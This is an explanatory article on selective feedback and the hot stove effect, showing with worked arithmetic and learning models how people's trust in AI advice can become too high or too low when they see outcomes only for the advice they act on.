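# Selective feedback and the hot stove effect in reliance on AI advice

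## When the outcome of advice is seen and when it is not

Selective feedback is feedback that people receive only after making certain choices. Suppose a doctor's software marks a scan as suspicious and recommends a biopsy. If the doctor orders the biopsy, the result shows whether the warning was right. If the doctor dismisses the warning as a false alarm and sends the patient home, the patient may later fall ill and see someone else, or may stay well, and the doctor may never find out. Over a career, the doctor's opinion of the software will be based mostly on the warnings the doctor acted on.

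The problem predates the software. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, a review of research on judgment, asked how an employer can assess the performance of applicants it turned away. Three years earlier, they had used the same point to explain why people stay confident in poor judgments, which they called the illusion of validity. Jerker Denrell and James March, who studied learning in organisations, later described the hot stove effect, in which low opinions tend to last because people avoid what they think poorly of and so stop learning about it. Computer scientists who train models on records of past decisions found the same problem and called it selective labels. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, applied it to the supervision of machines, using the biopsy as their example. They use the term verification bias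 for situations where a supervisor learns whether the machine was right only in the cases where the supervisor acted.

### What the doctor sees

Advice can be right or wrong, and the person who gets it can follow it or decline it. That makes four cells. For a warning that recommends a biopsy, they look like this:

| | The warning was right | The warning was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor follows it and orders the biopsy | Visible: the laboratory finds disease | Visible: the laboratory finds none |
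| The doctor declines it and orders nothing | Hidden, unless the disease shows itself later and word gets back | Hidden: the patient stays well and nobody tests |

Nearly all of the doctor's evidence comes from the top row. The bottom row, where the doctor declines the warning, holds some of the doctor's worst mistakes and some of the best calls, and the two look alike on the day. Whether or not the doctor is good at spotting false alarms, the experience of declining a warning is much the same, because the patient leaves and the next one comes in.

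Whether a doctor learns if the software's advice was right depends on whether anyone performs a biopsy. When the software warns of disease, following the advice reveals the truth and declining it does not. When the software rates a scan as clear, a doctor who agrees orders no biopsy and learns nothing, while a doctor who overrules the software and takes tissue finds out whether it was right. *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a June 2023 press release from ESMT Berlin, the business school where de Véricourt and Gurkan teach, reports that when humans took no follow-up action, they sometimes never saw whether the recommendation was correct, and their trust in the machine did not change.

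An outcome can also be hidden at first and seen later. *Recognizing and Controlling Bias* (Obuchowski, 2022), a set of teaching slides on imaging research, uses "verification bias" in its medical sense, where patients with one kind of test result go on to the definitive test more often than the others, which distorts estimates of the first test's accuracy. One example is a proposed study of tomosynthesis, a newer kind of breast imaging. Patients with a positive result have a biopsy, while those with a negative result return six months later for a mammogram, which provides another image but not a tissue sample.

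Researchers who study reliance on AI use the same four cells. They call it appropriate to accept right advice or reject wrong advice, over-reliance to accept wrong advice, and under-reliance to reject right advice. An experimenter can fill in the whole table because they chose questions with known answers. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects that this scheme judges people by whether the advice was correct, which they learn only afterwards. It proposes instead that reliance is appropriate when people defer to a machine whose expected performance is better than their own. This is fairer to the doctor, who should not be blamed for bad luck, but it requires an estimate of how good the machine is, and the doctor has little except the top row to estimate from.

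### Full, selective and absent feedback

With full feedback, people learn the result of every case, whether or not they acted or followed the advice. For example, people can see whether it rained even if they ignored the weather forecast. Share prices are also public, so someone who ignored a tip to buy can work out what the tip would have earned. But people have less reason to follow a share they don't own, so full feedback can become selective because they don't check the price.

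Selective feedback is normal in lending, because a bank sees repayment or default only if it makes the loan. Similarly, an employer sees job performance only if it hires the applicant. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) calls this selective labels, which it defines as the lack of observed outcomes under one of the possible decisions. Computer scientists discuss bail more than any other case. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), a defendant who makes bail returns to the community, where any outcome is possible, so past bail decisions censor the outcomes that risk-assessment tools are meant to predict. In child welfare, according to *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), agencies see some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the cases they chose to investigate. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*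 (2024) surveys the literature and finds further examples in laboratory testing, student placement, financial auditing, social media moderation and wildlife conservation.

In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model turns what the decision-maker knows about an applicant, X, into a score f(X). The decision-maker accepts the applicant if f(X) ≥ τ, where τ is a fixed cut-off, and sees the outcome Y only after accepting. In lending, the cut-off therefore determines both who gets a loan and what the lender can learn. A model trained only on accepted applicants has no outcomes for those who were refused. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that an outcome unseen under one decision-maker might have been seen under another.

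Feedback is absent when people don't learn the outcome unless they look for it, whether or not they followed the advice. This is true of much of what people now ask chatbots to do. A summary of a long report can read smoothly even if it omits the most important paragraph, and a drafted letter with a wrong date looks like any other letter. Code is a partial exception because some errors stop the program at once, but others appear only with an unusual input. In all these uses, people learn whether the output was right only if somebody checks it or something breaks. Checking a summary means reading the report, which is often what people wanted to avoid by asking for the summary.

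AI advice can be hard to check. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people most often consult language models about things they do not know, which leaves them badly placed to spot errors. The researchers also note that outside evidence tends to be poor. The results of financial, dietary or career advice come late. A job application can fail for many reasons besides the cover letter that a chatbot wrote. Historical, interpersonal and political questions may never get a decisive answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. It also cites earlier research in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion examined its reasoning less closely.

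Someone may ask the same chatbot whether it will rain, which applicant to interview and what a contract says. They may then get full feedback on the rain, selective feedback on the applicant and none on the contract. It would be natural but risky to trust the chatbot about the contract because its weather forecasts seemed good.

Jones and colleagues tested how people rely on AI advice with and without feedback. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. Participants in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, whichever answer they had settled on, while those in the second never learned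 it. According to the study's summary figures, people who received feedback sided with a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and with a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, people sided with the unhelpful model no less often than with the helpful one (48% against 38%).

Feedback did not fully protect people from bad advice. In the first experiment, the unhelpful model still persuaded 61% of its participants in the last conversation, after four wrong answers in a row. For that conversation, the researchers had picked a question the participant felt unsure about. The participants in the first two experiments were psychology undergraduates, and an assistant that is always wrong is unusual. But this extreme case strengthens the finding, because if people without feedback cannot tell an adviser that is always wrong from one that is always right, they are unlikely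 to notice one that is wrong one time in twenty.

### Three questions that tend to blur into one

Suppose a manager is far too confident in her ability to judge job applicants, or in the software that ranks them for her. Her overconfidence could have at least three causes, which discussions of learning from experience often fail to distinguish.

She sees how her hires turn out but never sees the rejected applicants at work, which may be the cause of the trouble. This is selective feedback in the strict sense, and it would affect even a perfectly fair-minded person.

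A manager could also have full feedback on every applicant and still end up with a flattering picture, because she weighs the good and the bad unequally. Zimmermann (2019) found in experiments that positive feedback had a lasting effect on people's beliefs, while the effect of negative feedback faded. The evidence suggested that people recalled positive feedback better than negative feedback, and incentives to hold accurate beliefs reduced the difference.

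Managers don't see how the applicants they rejected would have performed. *Why don't they learn*, a commentary on managers' attachment to poor hiring methods, suggests that they probably assume their rejections were correct, which gives them many apparent successes. This is a conjecture about managers, but there is experimental work on the habit itself. In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin and colleagues reported that people's experience in a simple decision task was partly reconstructed from their general knowledge of the task, rather than being a plain record of the outcomes they had observed. Constructivist coding means storing an unseen outcome in memory as if the expected outcome had occurred.

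In the same experiment, however, selective feedback did not impair performance. *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions* (Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth, 2012) also found only a small gap in performance after 300 rounds of practice, though people who got feedback only after saying yes generally said yes less often. So missing outcomes need not mislead people who make sensible guesses about them.

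The remedies also differ. Finding out what happened to rejected applicants would help a manager who imagines they all failed, but it would do little for one who forgets her bad hires. Paying managers a bonus for accurate beliefs would not provide results that nobody collected.

### Base rate, hit rate, forgone outcome and exploration

The base rate is the share of all cases, before any selection, that would turn out well (or, in medicine, the share that have the condition). The hit rate is the share of accepted or acted-upon cases that turn out well. In the notation above, where Y = 1 is a good outcome and O = 1 is acceptance, the base rate is P(Y = 1) and the hit rate is P(Y = 1 | O = 1).

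A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. A manager hires 20 of 100 applicants, and 15 of the 20 do well, a hit rate of 75%. That is better than chance if 60 of the 100 applicants would have done well, but worse than chance if 80 would have. With selective feedback, she can't tell which is the case, because she never learns how the applicants she rejected would have done.

A forgone outcome is the result that the option not chosen would have had. The standard statistical model of decisions with hidden forgone outcomes is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds and sees only the payout of the machine she plays. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* links this model to lending and bail, where the decision-maker also sees only the result of the action taken.

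Acting does not always reveal whether advice was good, either. A biopsy reveals a fact about the patient that was already true before the doctor's decision. Judging treatment advice requires comparing what happens with the treatment to what would happen without it, and only one of these can be observed. If a patient takes a drug and recovers, nobody sees how she would have fared without it. *Ground(less) Truth* treats this as a separate source of error from selective labels, and rightly, because collecting more outcomes from treated patients will not remove it.

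Exploration means choosing an option partly to learn from it, and not only for its expected result. Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip well and gives those customers better service. Good service may itself raise the tip, so his predictions can come true even if he has no ability to predict tips. To test his judgment, he would have to give some promising customers poor service and some unpromising ones good service. If his judgment is sound, he will lose money by doing this. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people who understand the dilemma would necessarily choose to learn. Their doubt is reasonable, because the waiter would lose the money immediately, while any benefit from what he learned might not come for months, if at all.

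### Two ways for the evidence to stop

People can stop learning about an AI tool by giving it up or by accepting its output unchecked. In both cases their opinion of it stops changing. Giving up the tool means there are no new outcomes to learn from, whereas outcomes keep occurring when people accept its output unchecked, but nobody notices them.

One lawyer might try an AI system on three contracts, catch a serious mistake and never use it again. Another might use it daily to summarize contracts and file the summaries unread. After a year, the second lawyer would have several hundred summaries, an unknown share of them faulty, and could learn a good deal by comparing twenty with the original contracts. The first would have nothing to compare, so to learn more she would have to use the tool again and spend time on something she believes is bad.

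A doctor who overrules individual warnings but leaves the software running is somewhere between the two lawyers. The warning stays on record even though no biopsy followed, and someone could later compare it with the patient's file.

For the lawyer who files everything unread, checking is a separate decision from doubting the tool or relying on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly sorts studies of AI errors into skepticism, verification and reliance. A person can distrust a summary and still be too busy to open the contract. Effort and incentives also play a part. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people relied less on wrong advice once verifying it became more worth the effort.

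Errors in unchecked work can also surface without anyone looking for them, as when a client complains or a program crashes, though this may happen late and after serious damage. But someone who abandons a tool doesn't see the hours it would have saved. The first lawyer spends an afternoon reading a contract, as she always has, and sees no sign that it could have taken less time.

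## How selected outcomes keep up confidence in poor judgment

By the late 1970s, psychologists had plenty of evidence that people, including experts, are poor at judgment and prediction. In some clinical studies, predictions had no validity at all. Yet people were very confident in their judgments. Einhorn and Hogarth tried to resolve this contradiction in *Confidence in Judgment: Persistence of the Illusion of Validity* (1978). It is puzzling that this unearned confidence persists, because someone who has hired staff for twenty years should have noticed if she is bad at it.

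The paper concerns judgments that people use to choose between actions and later check against what happened. For example, an employer hires the applicants she rates highly and sees a year later how they are doing, but she doesn't see how the rejected applicants would have done. The paper discusses both these missing results and the difficulty people have in looking for evidence that would prove their beliefs wrong.

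### Testing a belief only where it predicts success

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, analyse this weakness through a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Wason gave people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule behind them by proposing other sets of three. He told them whether each set fit the rule. Someone who guessed "increasing by 2" would typically try 6, 8, 10 and similar sets, which always fit because the actual rule was "increasing numbers". Only a set that broke the person's own rule, such as 2, 4, 7, could expose the mistake. People tried few such sets and often became quite confident in their guesses anyway.

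Klayman and Ha call this a positive test strategy, in which people examine the cases they expect to have the property of interest. An employer who hires only the applicants she likes does the same. She can learn from her hires that she accepts people who do badly, but not that she rejects people who would do well. If her standards are too narrow, as "increasing by 2" was, her hires will succeed and she will see nothing wrong.

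Positive testing can also work well, because it can reveal that a guess is too broad. If Wason's rule had been "consecutive even numbers", someone who guessed "increasing by 2" might have tried 1, 3, 5 and been told no. Similarly, an employer who hires almost anybody soon meets people who can't do the job. Klayman and Ha conclude that positive testing is a good general habit that goes wrong in particular situations.

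Hiring is one of the harder situations because the employer would have to pay a salary to someone she expects to fail, whereas testing a set that breaks the rule in Wason's puzzle takes only one more guess. Even when people can buy evidence, they may choose the wrong kind. In *Positive confirmation bias in the acquisition of information*, Jones and Sugden let people choose what information to buy before they made a decision. People favoured confirming information both in what they bought and in how they used it, and experience did not remove the bias.

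### From feedback to confidence

Einhorn and Hogarth built a model of how people gain and keep confidence in their own judgment. Confidence depends on experience and on the frequency and importance of positive and negative feedback. That feedback depends partly on how good the person's judgment is, but also on the base rate, the selection ratio (the share of all cases that the person accepts) and any effect that acting has on the result. Their 1981 review, *Behavioral Decision Theory*, reports that people could become and stay overconfident in poor judgment under a wide range of these conditions.

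A much simpler version of their model shows how frequency and importance trade off. Suppose each success raises the employer's confidence by one unit and each failure lowers it by k units. If eight of every ten hires succeed, her confidence rises by 8 and falls by 2k, so it grows as long as a failure counts for less than four times as much as a success. It would grow just as fast if she had chosen the ten at random and eight had succeeded.

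People may also remember how often they succeeded but not their success rate. The review describes experiments with simulated opinion polls, in which the psychologist William Estes found that people stored outcomes as frequencies, not probabilities. To turn a count of successes into a probability, a person must also notice and remember the times when success did not occur, which takes more attention and memory. An employer may vividly remember forty good hires, but it takes more work to recall how many people she hired in total, and she lacks the information to know how many would have been good anyway.

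The review cites evidence that larger payoffs do not necessarily reduce extreme overconfidence. It also questions the idea that people will turn to experts or decision aids when the stakes are high, since they would first have to realize that they don't know the answer. A confident employer with a good record has little reason to suspect that their own judgment is lacking.

The model shows that experience could produce the illusion, not that it usually does. Missing outcomes are certainly not the only cause. Clean Language's *The illusion of validity*, a web page on an article by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, describes his early work on a team that assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. The team received regular feedback on how the soldiers performed. Kahneman concluded that the team's ability to predict performance at the officer school was negligible, and that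 its certainty about individual candidates was largely useless. That certainty must have come from something other than a record that made the team's predictions look good.

### How a useless judge gets a good record

A short calculation shows how much of a good record can come from the base rate. Suppose a share p of all cases are good. The judge accepts a share s of the good cases and a share f of the bad ones. Out of N cases, she therefore accepts psN good ones and (1 − p)fN bad ones, which gives:

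hit rate = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

A judge who cannot tell good from bad accepts both at the same rate, so s = f. The common factor cancels, and the hit rate becomes p / (p + 1 − p) = p. If 80% of applicants would do well, about 80% of the people an employer hires by coin toss will do well. An adviser who recommends applicants at random will therefore appear to be right about 80% of the time.

A judge can even do worse than chance and still look good. Suppose 90% of cases are good and she accepts 40% of the good ones but 60% of the bad ones. Out of 100 cases, she accepts 36 good and 6 bad, a hit rate of 86%.

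Writing the formula in odds separates the judge from her surroundings. The odds are the number of good cases for each bad one, so a hit rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The formula then becomes:

odds among accepted cases = odds among all cases × (s / f)

The ratio s/f measures how much more readily the judge accepts a good case than a bad one, and it is the only part that reflects her skill. The same 80% hit rate can come from very different judges:

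| Base rate | s/f for an 80% hit rate | What the judge is doing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | Accepting good cases 16 times as readily as bad ones |
| 50% | 4 | Accepting good cases 4 times as readily |
| 80% | 1 | Guessing |
| 90% | 0.44 | Accepting bad cases more than twice as readily as good ones |

Luck at the start can add to the effect. If 80% of applicants would do well in the job, about 33% of employers who hire by coin toss would see their first five hires all succeed (0.8 to the fifth power). If only 50% of applicants would do well, the figure falls to about 3%.

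*Why don't they learn* suggests that managers may count their rejections as correct decisions, which would make their record look even better. The commentary discusses two beliefs that the psychologist Scott Highhouse attributes to managers: that selection decisions can be nearly 100% correct, and that experience develops the intuition for making them. Counting rejections as correct would support both beliefs. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants would do well and a manager hires 20 at random. Sixteen of the hires succeed, so her visible hit rate is 80%. If she also counts all 80 rejections as correct, she will credit herself with 96 right decisions out of 100. But 64 of the people she rejected would have done well, so only 32 of her decisions were right.

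Einhorn called tasks of this kind "outcome-irrelevant learning structures", and the 1981 review also discusses them. If a person misunderstands how such a task works, good outcomes do not correct poor judgment and may make it worse. The review gives the example of a shopper who buys only products that meet all of several requirements. She is happy with what she buys, and her satisfaction may reinforce the rule, the particular purchases or both. She may not know that she follows a rule. In *Learning from experience and suboptimal rules in decision making*, Einhorn (1982) examined more broadly how people test their rules of thumb and keep them in the face of experience.

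### How the selection ratio matters

The selection ratio, ps + (1 − p)f, is the denominator of the formula. It doesn't change the expected hit rate of a judge who guesses. Whether she accepts 5% of cases or 95%, about a share p of those she accepts will turn out well. But it determines how many outcomes she doesn't see. Suppose an employer hires 20 of 100 applicants and 16 do well. The 80 she rejected could include anywhere from 0 to 80 good applicants, so the base rate could be anything from 16% to 96%. At 16%, she hired every good applicant, and at 96%, she did worse than chance. If she had hired 90 and 72 had done well, her hit rate would still be 80%, but the base rate would have to lie between 72% and 82%.

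A judge with some skill can also raise her hit rate by being stricter, even if her decisions get worse overall. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants, half of them good. With a lenient cut-off, she hires 40 good applicants and 20 bad ones, a hit rate of 67%. With a strict cut-off, she hires 15 good and 3 bad, a hit rate of 83%. She makes 30 mistakes with the lenient cut-off (20 bad hires and 10 good applicants rejected) and 38 with the strict one, so her decisions are worse if a mistaken rejection is as bad as a mistaken hire. But 35 of those 38 mistakes are good applicants she turned away, and because she never sees them at work, they don't lower her hit rate.

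A judge's hit rate also depends on how many cases are good and how many she has to accept. If 80 of 100 cases are good and she has to accept 50, even the worst possible judge, who accepts all 20 bad cases, has a hit rate of 60%. If only 20 are good and she has to accept 50, a perfect judge can reach just 40%, so someone comparing the two hit rates would promote the wrong judge.

### When acting changes the outcome

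Accepting a case often changes the outcome as well as revealing whether the case was good. A new employee gets training, and a borrower gets money that may save the business. These treatment effects can make a judgment look right.

Suppose 70% of cases would turn out well if left alone, and acting rescues half of the rest. A judge with no skill accepts good and bad cases at the same rate. Of every 100 cases she accepts, 70 would have gone well anyway and her action rescues 15 of the other 30, so she appears to be right 85% of the time. In general, if a share p of cases would go well anyway and acting rescues a share t of the others, her hit rate is p + (1 − p)t.

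Treatment effects also hide differences between judges. With the same 70% base rate, a skilled judge who accepts good cases three times as readily as bad ones would have a hit rate of 87.5% without any rescue, compared with 70% for the useless judge. If acting rescues half the bad cases, the rates rise to about 94% and 85%, which halves the gap. Good training therefore makes it harder for an organisation to notice that it selects recruits poorly.

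The waiter from the 1981 review gives better service to customers he expects to tip well. He has full feedback, because he sees every tip, including those from the customers he neglected. Suppose 60% of customers tip well after good service and 40% after poor service, whoever they are. The customers he favoured will tip well more often, and he will conclude that he can pick good tippers. Seeing the other customers' tips doesn't correct this belief, because he gave them worse service. If he varied the service independently of his predictions, he would find that 60% tipped well after good service and 40% after poor service, whether or not he had expected them to.

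Universities can have a similar problem. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* measures the success of 111 graduate students by faculty ratings on a five-point scale from "dropped out" to "outstanding". According to the paper, these subjective impressions also mainly determine what job, if any, a student gets after leaving. If professors then took their students' careers as proof that they could recognise talent, they would be counting the effect of their own opinions as evidence that those opinions were right.

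### What the success of accepted AI recommendations mixes together

The same arithmetic applies when the recommendation comes from software. A recruiter might use an AI tool to pick promising applicants from a pool of 1,000, half of whom would do well. She interviews the applicants it recommends, then hires and trains some of them. The table shows two such recruiters, one with a useful tool and one with a tool that picks at random.

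| | Useful tool | Tool that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| The tool recommends | 300 good, 150 bad | 250 good, 250 bad |
| The recruiter hires | 200 good, 50 bad | 200 good, 50 bad |
| Training rescues | 25 of the 50 | 25 of the 50 |
| Hires who do well | 225 of 250 (90%) | 225 of 250 (90%) |

Both recruiters can truthfully report that 90% of the AI recommendations they accepted worked out. With the useful tool, the odds of a good applicant double from 1 to 1 in the whole pool to 2 to 1 among those recommended, and the recruiter's interviews double them again. With the guessing tool, only the interviews improve the odds. The recruiter who uses the guessing tool is the better interviewer, but if she credits the software for her results, she may start to interview less carefully, and her success rate will then fall.

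Someone who writes with a chatbot can go through the same steps in ten minutes. She asks for a cover letter, discards two drafts, takes the third and rewrites half of it. She gets an interview. Perhaps any competent letter would have got her one, because the firm was short of staff. Her success combines the chatbot's skill, her choice among the drafts, her editing and a favourable base rate, but she could easily remember the letter as the chatbot's work alone.

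The firm needs a different comparison to measure each ingredient. To measure the recruitment tool's skill, it would have to compare applicants the tool recommended with those the tool did not, before the recruiter filters either group, and give both groups the same training. To measure the recruiter's filter, it would compare the recommended applicants she wanted to hire with those she wanted to reject, again with the same training. It can measure the effect of training only if similar hires get different amounts of it. To decide whether to pay for the tool, the firm would also have to compare recruiters who use it with equally good recruiters who don't, because a skilled tool adds nothing if it only finds the applicants they would have found themselves.

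Most of these comparisons require outcomes for people whom the firm would normally turn away. The comparison is easier with written work, because the chatbot user can save each draft and mark its errors before she edits or discards it.

A firm that has outcomes only for its hires can still check whether those with the strongest recommendations did better than those with the weakest. Kahneman's team could make this check because it had both its own assessments and the soldiers' later performance. But the result can be misleading. An applicant with a weak recommendation probably got the job only after an excellent interview, while one with a strong recommendation could get it after a mediocre one. The two groups may then perform equally well, even if the tool's scores predict performance among applicants in general. The comparison can also make the tool look better than it is, if managers give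 more help to the hires it rated highly.

### When a high hit rate is evidence of skill

A high hit rate is evidence of skill if it is well above the measured base rate for the same kind of cases, there are enough cases to rule out luck, and acting on the judgment could not itself have produced the result. To credit the tool rather than its user, one must also know how much the user filtered its advice.

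Searching the scientific literature can meet these conditions. Suppose a researcher knows from reading a large random sample that 1% of 10,000 abstracts are relevant to her question. An AI tool picks out some of the abstracts, and 70% of its picks turn out to be relevant. The odds have risen from 1 to 99 up to 7 to 3, a factor of 231. Reading an abstract does not make it relevant, so there is no treatment effect. Even if she had thrown out the most obvious mistakes before counting, and this had improved the odds tenfold, the tool would still account for a factor of about 23. If the tool had picked at random, only about 1% of its picks would have been relevant, and she would soon have noticed.

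Her 70%, however, doesn't account for the relevant abstracts that the tool left out. If she needed 100 abstracts and the tool picked 20, of which 14 were relevant, it missed 86 of those she needed.

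## The hot stove effect: why low opinions outlast high ones

Selective feedback can also keep an opinion too low. An employer who overrates a university's graduates will hire some and find out that they are ordinary. If she underrates them, she won't hire any, so she won't find out that she was wrong. The effect is named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits down on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either.

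People and organisations often avoid risk and resist change. The usual explanation is that they dislike uncertainty, but Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, proposed instead that anyone who repeats what has worked will tend to drop options that at first look worse than they are, even if she doesn't dislike risk.

### How the model works

In Denrell and March's model, a learner repeatedly chooses between two options. The safe option always pays 10. The risky option also pays 10 on average, but with a standard deviation of 10, so it often pays nothing or twice as much. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* (2023), a study of why company founders move in and out of ordinary jobs, restates the model's equations and settings.

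In each round, the learner takes the risky option with probability p, which starts at 0.5. She sees the payoff of the option she chose, but not of the other. She then compares this payoff with her aspiration level, the payoff she has come to expect, and adjusts p. If the risky option pays more than she expected, or the safe one pays less:

new p = p + a(1 − p)

If the risky option pays less than she expected, or the safe one pays more:

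new p = (1 − a)p

If the payoff is close to her aspiration level, p stays the same. The number a is the speed of learning, which Denrell and March set at 0.4. The aspiration level L starts at 10 and moves toward each new payoff O:

new L = (1 − b)L + bO, with b = 0.5

Suppose she tries the risky option first and it pays 0. Her p falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and her aspiration level falls from 10 to 5. She will now probably take the safe option, which always pays 10. If she does, the payoff exceeds her aspiration level, so p falls again, to 0.18. Her aspiration level rises to 7.5, but the safe option still beats it the next time she takes it, and p falls to about 0.11. She has learned nothing more about the risky option, yet she is less and less likely to try it. The chance that she avoids it for the next twenty rounds is more than 40%.

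If the risky option pays 20 the first time, p rises to 0.7 and her aspiration level rises to 15. She will probably take the risky option again, and because about 69% of its payoffs are below 15, she is likely to be disappointed soon.

*A Carnegie perspective* also simulated learners who relied only on their own experience. In 500 runs, none returned to the risky option for another spell after settling on the safe one.

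### Versions with an estimate

Denrell and March's learner doesn't estimate what either option is worth. She only becomes more or less inclined to choose it. In other versions of the model, the learner keeps an estimate z of each option's value and moves it toward every payoff x she sees:

new z = (1 − b)z + bx

The estimates then determine her choice. Under one common rule, called matching, she chooses each option in proportion to its estimate:

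chance of choosing the risky option = z(risky) / (z(risky) + z(safe))

Suppose both estimates start at 10 and b is 0.5. A payoff of 20 from the risky option raises her estimate of it to 15, which gives her a 60% chance of choosing it next time. A payoff of 0 lowers the estimate to 5 and the chance to 33%, so she is almost twice as likely to test an estimate that is 5 too high as one that is 5 too low.

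Feldman's thesis on how animals choose between food sources describes March's 1996 simulations of three such learning rules. All three rules made learners avoid the risky option at first. The avoidance eventually disappeared in learners who used a plain average of past payoffs, but it lasted in those who used the moving average above or adjusted their choice probabilities directly.

The difference comes from how much weight the latest payoff gets. In a plain average of a hundred payoffs, the latest counts for 1%, so the estimate settles near the true value as long as the learner still tries the option now and then. In a moving average with b = 0.5, the latest payoff always counts for half, so an unlucky low one can make her avoid the option no matter how long she has known it.

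### Risky and unfamiliar options

The bias against risky options does not require any particular attitude to risk. In *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), Denrell proved that even a risk-neutral person, who cares only about average payoffs, may learn to prefer a sure thing to an uncertain option with the same average. This holds for uncertain options with symmetrically distributed payoffs, even if she follows an optimal learning policy.

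The direction of the bias can reverse if the uncertain option usually does slightly better than average and occasionally does terribly. Suppose an AI tool saves ten minutes on 19 of every 20 tasks and loses 190 minutes on the other one. On average it saves nothing. But about 60% of users will have ten successes in a row at the start, and they will think the tool is excellent, at least until it fails.

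Denrell and March found that learning is biased against new options as well as risky ones. New options are at a disadvantage because people have had less practice with them. Someone's first attempts with unfamiliar software, for example, are usually her worst because she doesn't yet know how to use it. If she judges the software by those attempts, she is comparing it with an old method she has practiced for years.

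A dislike of risk would also produce cautious choices, so we can't tell from caution alone which explanation is right. If the first 10 units of payoff are worth more to someone than the next 10, she has a good reason to choose a certain payoff over a risky one. Feldman calls this apparent risk sensitivity because the person is choosing the option she values more. Showing people the payoffs they passed up should help distinguish the two explanations, since it corrects mistaken estimates but doesn't change what people want.

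Evidence from working life is harder to interpret. *Hot Stove Effect*, a web page on Denrell's research, describes a study by Dittmar and Duchin of chief executives and finance chiefs. Those who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later ran companies with less debt and invested less. This is what the hot stove effect would predict, but these managers may also have learned something true about debt.

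### A better tool abandoned after two tries

Suppose an AI tool succeeds on 80% of a user's tasks and her old method succeeds on 60%. She knows the old method's rate from long experience, and she will give up the tool as soon as its average success rate falls below 60%. The tool has a 20% chance of failing the first task, in which case she gives it up at once. It has a further 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) of succeeding on the first task and failing the second, which brings its average down to 50%. So 36% of such users will give up the better tool within two tries.

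If the tool succeeds on only 40% of tasks, 16% of users will still see it succeed on their first two and keep using it. But the more they use it, the closer the success rate they see gets to 40%, and eventually they all stop. The table shows the share of users who have given up each tool.

| | After 1 try | After 2 tries | After 10 tries | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that succeeds on 80% of tasks | 20% | 36% | 41% | 43% |
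| Tool that succeeds on 40% of tasks | 60% | 84% | 96% | 100% |

Everyone who wrongly keeps the bad tool eventually discovers the mistake, but people who wrongly drop the good one never do, because they have gone back to their old method and it works as well as it did before.

Opinions of the good tool are also too low on average. After up to two tries, 64% of users have seen it succeed every time, 16% have seen it succeed half the time, and 20% have stopped using it because it failed on the first try. These success rates average 72%, but the average would have been 80% if everyone had tried twice. Most of the users who stopped would have seen the tool succeed on the second try, which would have raised their opinion of it from 0% to 50%.

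### Learning slowly

A learner who reacts less to each result keeps trying an option for longer after bad luck, so later results can offset it. In Denrell and March's model, a first payoff of 0 from the risky option lowers the probability of choosing it again (p) from 0.5 to 0.3 if the learning rate (a) is 0.4, but only to 0.45 if a is 0.1. The chance that she then avoids the risky option for twenty rounds is more than 40% at the higher learning rate and about 1% at the lower one.

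Denrell and March found that imprecise learning and unreliable memory have a similar effect, so forgetfulness can be useful. A manager who has half forgotten why the department stopped using a product may try it again.

But people who wait longer before dropping an option also keep bad options longer. Suppose the user decides to complete ten tasks with the AI tool before judging it. The chance that she wrongly drops the 80% tool by that point falls from 41% to about 3%. If she has the 40% tool, however, the chance that she still wants it after ten tasks rises from about 4% to 17%, and she will have had about two more failures in those ten tasks than with her old method. Whether she should wait depends on how many of the tools she might try are good and how much harm a failure does her.

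### When a low opinion only means less use

People often use an option less without avoiding it altogether. A firm that prefers graduates of one university may hire a few from another when not enough of its preferred candidates accept. Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that estimates are still too low on average even if a low opinion only leads to a smaller sample.

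In his illustration, a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She draws ten more if their average is positive and one more otherwise. She then averages all the payoffs, weighting them equally. The expected result is −0.141, below the true mean of 0, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average.

Suppose the first two payoffs average +1, so their sum is 2. The next ten payoffs sum to zero on average, so the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, only one more payoff follows, and the expected final average is −2/3, or about −0.67. Good and bad first impressions are equally common, but later evidence dilutes the good ones much more.

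The general result uses the same reasoning. Let u be the true mean, k the number of payoffs in the first sample, x̄₁ their average and n the number that follow. Then:

expected final average − u = Cov(k·x̄₁, 1/(k + n))

If n rises with x̄₁, then 1/(k + n) falls, so the covariance is negative and the final average is too low in expectation. This holds for any payoff distribution. Denrell also proved the same result for learners who use the moving average described earlier.

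The bias reverses if people collect more evidence after a bad start. A company that retests only the AI tools that did badly in a first trial will overrate its tools on average, because the retests correct for bad luck in the first trial but not for good luck.

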